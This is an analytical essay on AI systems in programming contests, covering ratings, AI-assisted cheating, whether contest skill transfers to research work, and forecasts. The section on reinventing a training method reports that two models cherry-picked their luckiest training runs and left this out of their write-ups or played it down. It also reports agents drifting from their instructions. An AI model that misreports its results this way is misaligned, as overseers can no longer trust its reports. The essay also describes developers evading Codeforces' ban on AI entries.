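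At the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that no team solved. This result would have ranked it second among the teams. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it competed remotely, started ten minutes late, and used several agents that proposed and tested solutions. The organisers confirmed that its solutions were correct but did not examine the system.

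In March 2026 the AI system GrandCode came first in three Codeforces rounds. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, describe it as the first AI to beat all human participants consistently in live contests. It solved all the problems in the three rounds in 51, 101 and 57 minutes respectively, and each round lasted at least two hours. On hard problems, it continued training during the contest, adjusting part of its model to the problem. But two of the rounds were for Division 2 alone, and people rated 2100 or higher (1900 when Division 1 has its own round at the same time) can enter such rounds only unofficially. The evidence that GrandCode beat the best human competitors therefore comes mainly from the 28 March round, which was open to everyone.

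Codeforces bans such entries. Li and colleagues submitted through ordinary accounts and held back all the solutions until the human contestants had nearly finished. Ignoring penalties for failed attempts, waiting lowered GrandCode's scores by 9% to 18% compared with submitting each solution as soon as it was ready, but it still came first.

OpenAI returned to AtCoder in July 2026 and won both divisions. The heuristic final now lasted two days, and the organisers had picked a problem they expected to suit people. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

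The seven-hour algorithm final had five problems, which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points, and the runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved the third or fifth problem. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power. It had no internet access. He said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems.

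In August 2026 NVIDIA ran a system on the problems from the informatics olympiad in Tashkent, which had 375 contestants (Zhong, 2026, *IOI 2026*). The system scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the olympiad didn't supervise it, but NVIDIA kept to the contestants' time, internet and submission limits. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports that five later runs of a simpler version scored between 495.0 and 545.8. The lowest score would have lost narrowly to the best contestant, so the live win was likely but not certain.

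### What live entry settles

Live entry prevents leaks and also replaces the invented solving times of a simulated contest with real ones. The real times can be longer than earlier results suggest. OpenAI's system had usually solved earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour, but in the 2026 final it needed about three hours for the fourth problem and longer for the fifth. Minaiev explained that both problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen.

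Live entry also stops a developer from picking a favourable contest after seeing the results, but only if outsiders know about every entry. AtCoder's finals meet this condition because *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) advertised the match against OpenAI before it took place. GrandCode used a different account in each round, so outsiders can't check whether it entered others. A system with an even chance of winning each round has a 12.5% chance of winning three particular rounds, but a 51% chance of winning three in a row somewhere in ten. Nothing suggests that Li and colleagues left out any losses, but a single public account would have let outsiders confirm this.

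### Parallel work, cost and fatigue

Working on every problem at once helps a system under ICPC's rules, which rank teams by the number of problems solved and break ties by the lowest total of the times at which each was solved. If each of ten problems takes 30 minutes, a team that solves them one after another has a total of 1,650 minutes, while a system that works on all ten at once has a total of 300.

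Systems can also make many more private attempts within the 50-submission limit that applied to everyone. NVIDIA's system wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem, using up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. Before the contest, NVIDIA compressed the model to make it 3.7 times as fast, because the researchers judged that many more answers were worth more than slightly better ones. On the 2025 olympiad, compression lowered the model's score with one answer per problem from 59.4% to 52.8%, or about 317 points, well short of the gold threshold of 438.

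OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used for its wins. In a forum thread started by jonathanirvings (2025), one commenter quotes a statement that OpenAI at the ICPC was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and suspects that it had an advantage over Google as well as over the students. The statement might only mean that OpenAI didn't have to use the teams' computers, so it doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI had.

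Human contestants also get tired. Dębiak described himself as "barely alive" by the end of the 2025 final. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) closed submissions overnight, which gave people a break that software doesn't need.

Whether these differences make a contest unfair depends on what one wants to learn from it. The 2026 results show convincingly that a well-funded developer can now get better programs in a few hours than the best individuals can write, but not that a model has more skill than a person for the same effort or money. NVIDIA's researchers make the same distinction. But cost is becoming a weaker objection. By the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had solved all the olympiad problems on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) leaderboard, at about $5 and $7 per test. Those were not live contests, so contamination may have helped.

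### Why a system that always wins has no definite rating

In April 2026, the top ten people in the Codeforces rankings had ratings between 3413 and 3792. If a system competed against all ten, the raffle version of the Elo formula would give its chance of coming first.

| System's rating | Chance of winning one contest | Chance of winning three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3800 | 25% | 2% |
| 4000 | 51% | 13% |
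| 4200 | 77% | 45% |
| 4600 | 97% | 91% |
| 5000 | 99.7% | 99% |

Three wins make a rating below about 3900 implausible but can't distinguish 4600 from 5000 or from any higher number.

The rating of an account that kept winning on Codeforces would mostly reflect how many contests it had entered. Suppose an AI system is so far ahead that its expected place is 1.02, meaning that an average of 0.02 rivals finish ahead of it. After a win, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, about 1.01, and finds the rating that would make this the expected place. That rating is about 120 points higher, because the average number of rivals finishing ahead has to halve. Codeforces then adds half the difference, or 60 points. Before the site applies its corrections, twenty wins in a row would add about 1,200 points, even if the system never improved.

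Rating a system by problem difficulty doesn't avoid the trouble, because when nobody solves a problem, as happened with two in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, the results can only establish its minimum difficulty. The remaining option is to rate AI systems against one another, as chess lists do, but this creates anchoring problems.

A single win doesn't prove that a system belongs at the top. In December 2025 ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that it made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, at a total cost of about $1,300. It had entered earlier contests from the same public account with AtCoder's permission, and the company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports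 that it placed 21st in one of them. Its estimated rating over all its contests was 2592, which ranked it 66th among active users. Because ALE-Agent sometimes lost, that rating is more informative than any perfect record.

### Rules against AI help

The same models that win contests can also help human contestants. In September 2024, soon after OpenAI announced o1, Codeforces limited the use of AI in its rounds. Mirzayanov explained that contestants may use AI to translate a problem and to complete routine code, but may not give it any part of a problem to solve or ask it why a submission failed. Outside contests, they may use it freely for practice.

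Codeforces mainly looks for matching programs that weren't public before the round. This catches people who copy from each other, but a model can write a different program for each user. Mirzayanov replied to this objection that the site also can't tell whether a contestant is really a large team, and that no online contest can strictly enforce all its rules.

AtCoder has tightened its rules several times.

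| Date | Contests affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Beginner and Regular | No AI for solutions or ideas; some code completion allowed |
| Before October 2025 | Regular, Division 1 | Ban extended to this division |
| October 2025 | Grand, the hardest series | Ban extended to this series; code completion banned in all three |
| August 2026 | Short heuristic | No conversational AI; some code completion allowed |
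| Planned | Long heuristic | Separate human-only and AI-assisted divisions |

AtCoder at first exempted the Grand contests from its AI ban because it planned to set only problems that AI couldn't solve. These contests still allowed unrestricted AI use in July 2025 (AtCoder, 2025), but the plan lasted less than a year. *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1* extended the ban to the harder Regular contests because models had begun to solve many of the easier problems there. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) then banned code completion because AtCoder found it impractical to distinguish finishing a line of code from suggesting an idea.

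The heuristic contests had a looser rule, which let contestants ask a model for help but not have it improve a program automatically in a loop. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that this stopped working because some chat services had begun to run such loops in response to ordinary requests, so users could break the rule without knowing it.

AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) adds the concern that a more expensive subscription buys a better model and more attempts. AtCoder is therefore considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would be the only one contestants could use. For long contests, it plans a Human Only Division and a With AI Division, but has not set a date.

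A rating in the AI-assisted division would measure a person together with the models that person can afford. A rating in the human-only division would stay closer to the old scale, provided entrants followed the rule against AI. If few people entered both divisions, the same rating could soon represent different strengths in each, as happened with separate chess rating lists.

### How much have ratings moved?

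The organisers have published little evidence. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024), AtCoder called the overall effect of AI on ratings "not significant at present" and gave user dissatisfaction as the reason for its ban. The statement included no figures and predates OpenAI's 2724 rating for o3 by three months, so it isn't evidence about 2026. AtCoder sounded more worried in August 2026, when it acknowledged that the old rules for heuristic contests had made it increasingly hard to ensure that results depended on people's own reasoning.

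Codeforces organisers have described cheating with AI but haven't measured how common it is. Um_nik, who coordinated a disputed round, wrote that nobody can fully prevent it online, and that the site's rules don't require authors to write problems that AI can't solve. Vladosiya explained one contested ban by pointing to abrupt changes in the user's coding style and a rise in rating to almost 2500 within three rounds.

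User complaints contain more numbers but are less reliable. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reports moving from 3141st to 3017th place after Codeforces removed accounts from a round, and concludes that about 4% of those ahead had cheated with AI. The change in rank is good evidence that the site removed 124 accounts, but some of them may have broken other rules. By the Codeforces formula, such a change in place is worth only a few rating points, and the cheats the site misses matter more.

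The evidence for undetected cheating consists only of suspicions. 123gjweq2 (2026), in *I guess cheaters are now affecting the top 10 of div 1s*, points to an account that rose from about 1000th in easy rounds to ninth in a Division 1 round within months, but concedes that it could be a strong player's second account. A commenter on a post by DNR guesses that cheats make up over a fifth of the top 100 in Division 1 even after removals. People who have lost rating points have a motive to suspect others of cheating, and a real newcomer can also improve quickly. Still, undetected AI use would produce the pattern they describe, and GrandCode's three accounts show that an AI system can take first place in rounds that ban AI.

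A better test would use supervised contests, where people can't get help. If AI use is inflating many online ratings, those ratings should predict supervised results less accurately than they did before 2024.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 equally good people, all rated 1600, enter a contest, and 40 of them secretly use an AI that performs at a 2400 level. The 4% share comes from the forum complaint, and the other inputs are invented. Each of the 40 would gain about 170 points in the first contest under the Codeforces formula, before corrections, and an average honest player would lose about 3.

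Hardly anyone would notice a loss of 3 points, but the assisted accounts keep taking points until they are rated 800 above the honest players. If the pool's total stays the same, the honest players end up at 1568 and the assisted accounts at 2368. The honest players have lost 32 points, which is 4% of 800, without getting any worse. If assisted accounts made up 20% of the pool, the honest players would lose 160 points.

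Now suppose a tester enters a model in a simulated contest based on these standings. If the model performs at 2000, it should normally finish behind about 91 of the 1,000 people. In the first contest with assisted accounts, it finishes behind about 87 honest players and 36 assisted ones, or about 124 after rounding. Because the assisted accounts are still rated 1600, the tester treats all 124 as players of that rating and calculates a rating of 1940 for the model.

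| Model's rating without assisted accounts | Simulated rating in the first contest | Simulated rating once the pool has settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1586 | 1568 |
| 2000 | 1940 | 1968 |
| 2400 | 2207 | 2368 |
| 2800 | 2534 | 2768 |

The strongest model loses 266 points in the first contest because most of the few entrants who beat it are assisted accounts whose ratings are far too low for their results. If Codeforces removed those accounts and the tester used the corrected standings, the model would get its full rating back. A simulated rating can therefore depend on when the tester downloaded the standings. A commenter on a post by DuyMinh3005 complained that Codeforces had not yet recalculated the ratings for one round and every contest after it. Codeforces later recalculated them.

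Rating a model by problem difficulty leads to the same error. Assisted accounts with low ratings solve hard problems, which makes the problems look easier than they are, so a model gets less credit for solving them.

Once the pool has settled, a 32-point error is small beside the hundreds of points that test setup can add. It would matter more if the share of assisted accounts kept growing, because the same human skill would earn a lower rating each time a new model was tested, and progress would look slower than it was. Legitimate practice with AI could have the same effect. If it makes everyone better at programming, a rating of 2000 will represent more skill than it used to, and an unchanged model will get a lower rating.

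## Whether contest strength carries over to other work

A contest rating predicts contest results, but AI developers publish programming ratings mainly because they see them as a sign of broader abilities, such as writing software or doing research. Many people once saw skill at chess the same way.

### Why chess strength stayed in chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Linking chess skill to broader ability is reasonable for people, because they learn chess with the same memory, patience and planning that they use elsewhere. A strong player is therefore probably good at some other things too.

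A chess engine has no such general abilities. Its search depends on exact rules, a full view of the board and a definite result. Programmers made engines stronger with better opening books, better rules for skipping moves and better scoring of positions, none of which helps with other work such as writing a letter. AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so skill at one did not carry over to the others. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly did for genetics, but he later complained that the field had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing.

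Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the term "artificial intelligence" still covers unrelated technologies, from chess programs to protein-structure prediction, and so makes them sound like a single technology. The objection is fair for chess engines but applies less to language models, because the same model can write code, summarise a contract and play passable chess. Training that improves one of these skills could improve the others.

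### Codeforces and software engineering

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports results on Codeforces and on two software engineering tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in existing software. HackerRank Astra has 65 small projects, such as adding a feature to a web application, and has no public test cases that a developer could use to filter a model's answers.

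The last column of the table shows the change on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The index has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI, the research group that produces it, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | HackerRank Astra, first attempt | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +8.1 points | +10.0 points | +7 |
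| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +8.6 points | +3.0 points | +7 |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | +22.8 points | – | +4 |

Each model scored higher than the last on every test, but the size of the improvement varied between tests. Codeforces ratings rose by a fairly steady 56, 48 and 46 points in successive steps for each percentage point gained on SWE-bench, but by 45 and then 137 points for each percentage point gained on HackerRank Astra. The largest Codeforces gain coincided with the smallest gain on the index. o3's Codeforces rating also depended on a scorer that chose among 1,162 answers, while OpenAI used no specialised selection on SWE-bench.

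The table also can't show that practice at contests made the models better engineers. OpenAI gave the later models more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which could have raised all the scores together. o1-ioi would have been a better test because OpenAI trained it further on contest problems, but the paper gives no software-engineering results for it.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

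Scores on quite different benchmarks tend to rise together. Researchers measure this with factor analysis, which finds a single number per model that explains as much of the variation in scores as possible. In 2023, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that one common factor accounted for 85% of the variation. The other 15% came from strengths and weaknesses on particular tests, and from noise. That year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Both studies predate reasoning models such as o1, and neither used contest ratings.

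A figure like 85% depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose the common factor contributes 85 units of variance across all models and everything else contributes 15. If the standard deviation of general ability is only a quarter as large among the leading models, the common factor's variance falls to a sixteenth, or about 5 units, while the other 15 stay. The common factor then explains only 26% of the variance among those models. A single general score can separate weak models from strong ones quite reliably and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models to use for a given job.

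More recent figures allow a rough check on programming. Five models have both an index score and a programming rating from LiveCodeBench Pro, which allows one attempt per problem.

| Model | Epoch index | Programming rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 1442 |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 2116 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2176 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2439 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 2887 |

The order is the same in both columns, and a straight line accounts for 93% of the variation in the ratings, though it misses Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 180 points. With only five models, spread over more than a year of fast progress, almost any two measures of ability would look closely related.

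Chess ratings fail even this easy test. Among seven models with both an index score and a Game Arena chess rating, a linear fit between the two accounts for 21% of the variation, and almost none without Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest player. Claude Opus 5 is 15 points above o3 on the index but 238 points below it at chess. So a programming rating seems to be a much better sign of a language model's general ability than a chess rating. One likely reason is that developers put far more effort into training models to program.

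### What a contest leaves out

Contest problems are short and specify exactly what a program must do, and an automatic judge checks whether it does. Much paid work has none of these features.

Task length is less of an obstacle for AI models than it used to be. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives these estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Most programming contests last less than 12 hours.

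It is harder for models to do without the exact problem statement and the automatic judge. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think most tests of AI research cover only the part where success is easy to check. Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises. The study gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to answer, with six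 days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what was worth publishing, failed to abandon approaches that weren't working, and drifted from their instructions.

This is good evidence of a gap, though it comes from only two papers, and it doesn't show that the gap is growing. To show that, someone would have to repeat the open-ended test with successive models and compare progress on it with progress on the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, but the two rates of progress can't be compared directly because a benchmark percentage and a reviewer's mark out of 6 have no common unit.

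Progress is not always fast in fields where people can check the results. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks at public records and finds that discoveries of software vulnerabilities have accelerated sharply and discoveries in mathematics have accelerated somewhat, with no dramatic change in optimisation, such as finding better solutions to standard problems. People can check results in all three fields, so something else must explain the difference. The records don't include discoveries that AI companies keep to themselves.

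### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of a whole research project. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for post-training, the stage of training that follows learning from bulk text. Each model had to invent a better method, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

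The result is the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method that a model's own method achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a share of 15% would mean a score of 51.5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and at equal training times it reached 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

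Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In a programming contest, extra attempts like these can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. o3 could write 1,162 programs because the judge would reject any that failed. Research usually has no such judge, so if a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level.

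Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. Models can do work of this kind when it is more routine. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt.

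The human standard in this test is very high because SDPO is a method that worked well enough to publish, and the comparison leaves out other people's many failed ideas. Epoch AI did not give a human researcher the same task and the same 3,000 hours, and a good one might well have found nothing either.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent did the programming in every case. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of use of an H100, a processor for AI work, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

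Each model's score was based on how much computing it needed to match the best expert attempt on a task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, needing about 43% of the computing. The 95% range for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress measured by final scores shows no such acceleration and has a doubling time of 14.6 months. Both can be true if experiments bring diminishing returns. If each doubling of computing power adds 3 points to the score, for example, a researcher who is four times as efficient will finish only 6 points higher.

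### Do the results conflict?

| | Epoch AI's test | Kirgis and colleagues | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | An existing method to beat | A paper's central question | A fixed problem and a coding agent |
| Left to the model | The idea, the code and the analysis | The whole study | Which experiments to run and what they show |
| Human standard | One successful published method | Good enough to publish | Best expert attempt on the same task |
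| Result | 15% of the gain for one model, none for the other | 2/6 and 1/6 | 2.3 times as efficient |

These results are compatible. TasteVal doesn't test choosing a problem or writing code, and a model can be very good at planning experiments on a given problem without being able to invent a new method. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that had to match SDPO, and it was compared with an easier human standard.

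Studies of research judgment in other settings have found similar results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

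Judging ideas may need its own training. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that eleven frontier models barely beat chance at ranking research pitches in management. Models they trained on journals' publication decisions did better.

### What one can infer from a programming rating

If one general-purpose model scores several hundred points higher than another in the same contests under the same test setup, it will probably also do better at software repair graded by tests and on most other benchmarks. The evidence for this is reasonably strong.

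The size of the lead doesn't carry over to other work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A small gain on a benchmark may be a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. The OpenAI results fit this, since o3 gained 1,051 Codeforces points but made an unremarkable gain on the index.

Developers built some systems, such as GrandCode and o1-ioi, for contests. These systems are closer to chess engines, so their ratings are also weaker evidence of how well they would do other work.

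A programming rating cannot replace direct tests of whether a model can choose a worthwhile question, recognize that a result is only noise, or report its failures honestly. Epoch AI has divided the work of researchers at a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, and a contest exercises only a few of them. Another reason to test these tasks separately is that a model that is excellent at running experiments may still be poor at deciding which ones matter.

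Direct tests have limits too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it did not consider its estimates of how long a task the model could complete to be robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

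## Forecasts made from ratings

Extrapolating a rating requires a series of comparable figures. For language models, the longest candidate is the Codeforces ratings that developers have published for their own systems, but few of those ratings come from the same test.

### The published ratings

| Released | System | Rating | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 392 | 10 contests, 10 attempts per problem |
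| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 808 | Up to 10 submissions |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 1258 | Up to 10 submissions |
| December 2024 | o1 | 1673 | Up to 10 submissions |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 2724 | Up to 10 submissions, chosen from 1,162 |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 2719 | Several attempts and a terminal |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | One attempt, no tools, no easy problems |
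| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max | 3206 | 10 answers drawn from 32, Division 1 |
| September 2026 | Colosseum, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4263 | Many agents that test their own programs |

GPT-4's rating of 392 depends on how failures were scored. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the model solved nothing in about half of its simulated contests, and that each of those counted as a rating of 0. Its rating in its best contest was about 1300. A method that didn't count failures as zeros would have rated GPT-4 well above 392 and made the later rise look smaller.

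Some developers warn against comparing their figures with others. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, rates models on 53 Division 2 problems as if they had submitted every solution at the start of the contest. It cautions that the results may not be comparable with human ratings, so the table omits the report's results.

The highest figure comes from Google Research. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for mathematical proofs, in which many copies of a model propose strategies, criticize one another's ideas and solve the problem in parts. They tested it on 222 problems chosen by the same rule as Deep Think's and rated it by problem difficulty. The system solved 213 problems and was rated 3918 when it couldn't run its programs, and it solved 218 and was rated 4263 when it could.

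Solving five more problems therefore added 345 points. Judging by the difficulties that Lin and colleagues publish, a rating of 3455 would require solving about 200 problems. If Google DeepMind used a similar formula for Deep Think, the 808-point gap between the two systems represents a difference of fewer than 20 solved problems.

The same model can have very different ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, 3052 in a table published by DeepSeek, and 3918 or 4263 as part of Colosseum.

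### One series, several trends

Fitting a straight line to different selections from these ratings gives very different rates of progress.

| Ratings included | Average gain per year |
|---|---|
| All nine | 1,140 |
| All except Colosseum | 1,070 |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 | 1,440 |
| The same three and o3 | 2,400 |
| o3, o4-mini, Deep Think and DeepSeek V4 | 510 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, one attempt: o4-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 900 |

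Most of the apparent surge in progress at o3, and of the sharp slowdown after it, probably comes from the scorer that chose o3's submissions. The published ratings rose by 731 points in the 14 months from o3 to Deep Think. If o3 had submitted one random answer per problem, its rating would have been about 2110, and the rise to Deep Think, which also had one attempt, would have been about 1,350 points. The second figure is a better estimate, but it is still imperfect because the two tests used different problems.

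Whether to include o3's rating, which came from a different setup, mattered to anyone forecasting in January 2025, when the highest human rating was 3985. A line through the ratings of GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and o3 reaches that level in late September 2025. Without o3, the line reaches it in late July 2026, the month when OpenAI won both AtCoder finals. A match that close from three data points is luck, but leaving out o3 did move the forecast in the right direction.

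### How the forecasts of 2025 did

A year earlier, RyanBeck (2024) had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024*? They put the chance at about 1%, and no AI won.

Expectations rose sharply after o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring new scientific knowledge* quotes Sam Altman as saying that o3 was the 175th best competitive programmer in the world, that an internal model was at about 50th, and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, was firmer in March 2025, predicting in Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025) that AI would pass humans at competitive coding that year, "forever".

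Moving from 175th to first required about 1,260 more points, more than the 1,051-point gap between o1 and o3, so ranks made the remaining distance look shorter than it was.

OpenAI's results in the rest of 2025 were mixed. Its system beat every team at the collegiate finals, but The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports a narrow loss to a human, and five contestants beat another OpenAI system at the informatics olympiad. The best evidence is a later remark by OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, reported by The Decoder. During the AtCoder algorithm final of July 2026, he said the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. So OpenAI's systems were probably not yet the best at the hardest contests around the turn of the year. Altman and Weil were about half a year too early, which is a good result for a forecast of this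 kind.

Prediction markets did worse, at least judged by their own criteria. The Manifold market *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* let people bet play money on whether a developer would announce and verify a rating above 3985 by the end of 2025. None of the ratings published that year came close.

| Date in 2025 | Probability | Traders | Squared error if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
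| 9 January | 69% | 3 | 0.48 |
| 31 January | 42% | 6 | 0.18 |
| 12 July | 25% | 25 | 0.06 |

The January price had a squared error above 0.25, the error from always answering 50%. That price also reflected the opinions of just three people. The Manifold prices at the end of January and in July were more reasonable.

Another market, *Top score on codeforces by an AI model at the end of 2025*, had 28 traders, and its forecast did not improve with time. It gave a score of 4000 or more a 66% chance on 4 April and a 72% chance eight days later. On both dates it gave a score below 2750 a 1% chance. That was the correct bracket, counting only the ratings in the series above, because o3 still held the record at the end of the year.

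A forecast of a published rating is partly a forecast of what developers will choose to publish. In 2025, OpenAI entered live contests instead of announcing a new record rating, and these markets had no agreed way to convert a contest win into a rating.

Whether AI progress beat Simon Skade's forecast depends on which event counts as reaching a rating of 4000. In about March 2025, Skade estimated a 10% chance that an AI would reach 4000 within 9 months, a 50% chance within 2.5 years and a 90% chance within 11.5 years. In *I updated my timelines*, Skade counts OpenAI's win at the collegiate finals, six months after the forecast, as roughly equivalent to 4000, which would put the milestone before the earliest of those dates. But one perfect score establishes only a minimum rating. If the AtCoder wins of July 2026 are the milestone instead, it took about 16 months, which falls between the 10%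 and 50% dates.

Skade drew two conclusions from the early result: AI was improving faster than expected, and competitive programming needed less general intelligence than expected. Both are reasonable, but they have opposite implications for how soon AI will be able to do other work. The rating alone can't show how much weight to give each.

Magnus Vinding's *Naive projection about o4 and beyond* extrapolates more mechanically, from gains of about 400 points between successive OpenAI models at similar cost and an assumed new model every three months. It projects a rating of about 3600 by December 2025, or 4300 with much more computing power. Two months later, Deep Think's rating of 3455 was over 1,000 points below the high-compute projection extended to that date. Vinding offered the projection as a baseline for noticing a slowdown, not as a confident prediction, but it can serve that purpose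 only if every new rating comes from the same setup.

One forecast about token use turned out too cautious. The Manifold market *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* asked whether a model would match o3's results on three tests, including its Codeforces rating, using at most a million tokens per question. It resolved yes on 27 December 2025, two years before its deadline.

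Forecasts of AI progress in general have also tended to be too cautious. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Altman and Weil fit that pattern. The Codeforces markets are an exception, probably because traders started from o3's inflated rating.

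### From a rating to a benchmark

A rating can also be an intermediate step in forecasting something else. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). It used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

The researchers first fit a line to the leading models' Arena ratings over time and extend it to get an expected rating for a future date. They then fit an S-shaped curve relating models' ratings to their scores on a benchmark, and use it to convert the expected rating into a predicted score. Using ratings lets them estimate the pace of progress from many models, even if only a few of those models have been tested on the benchmark.

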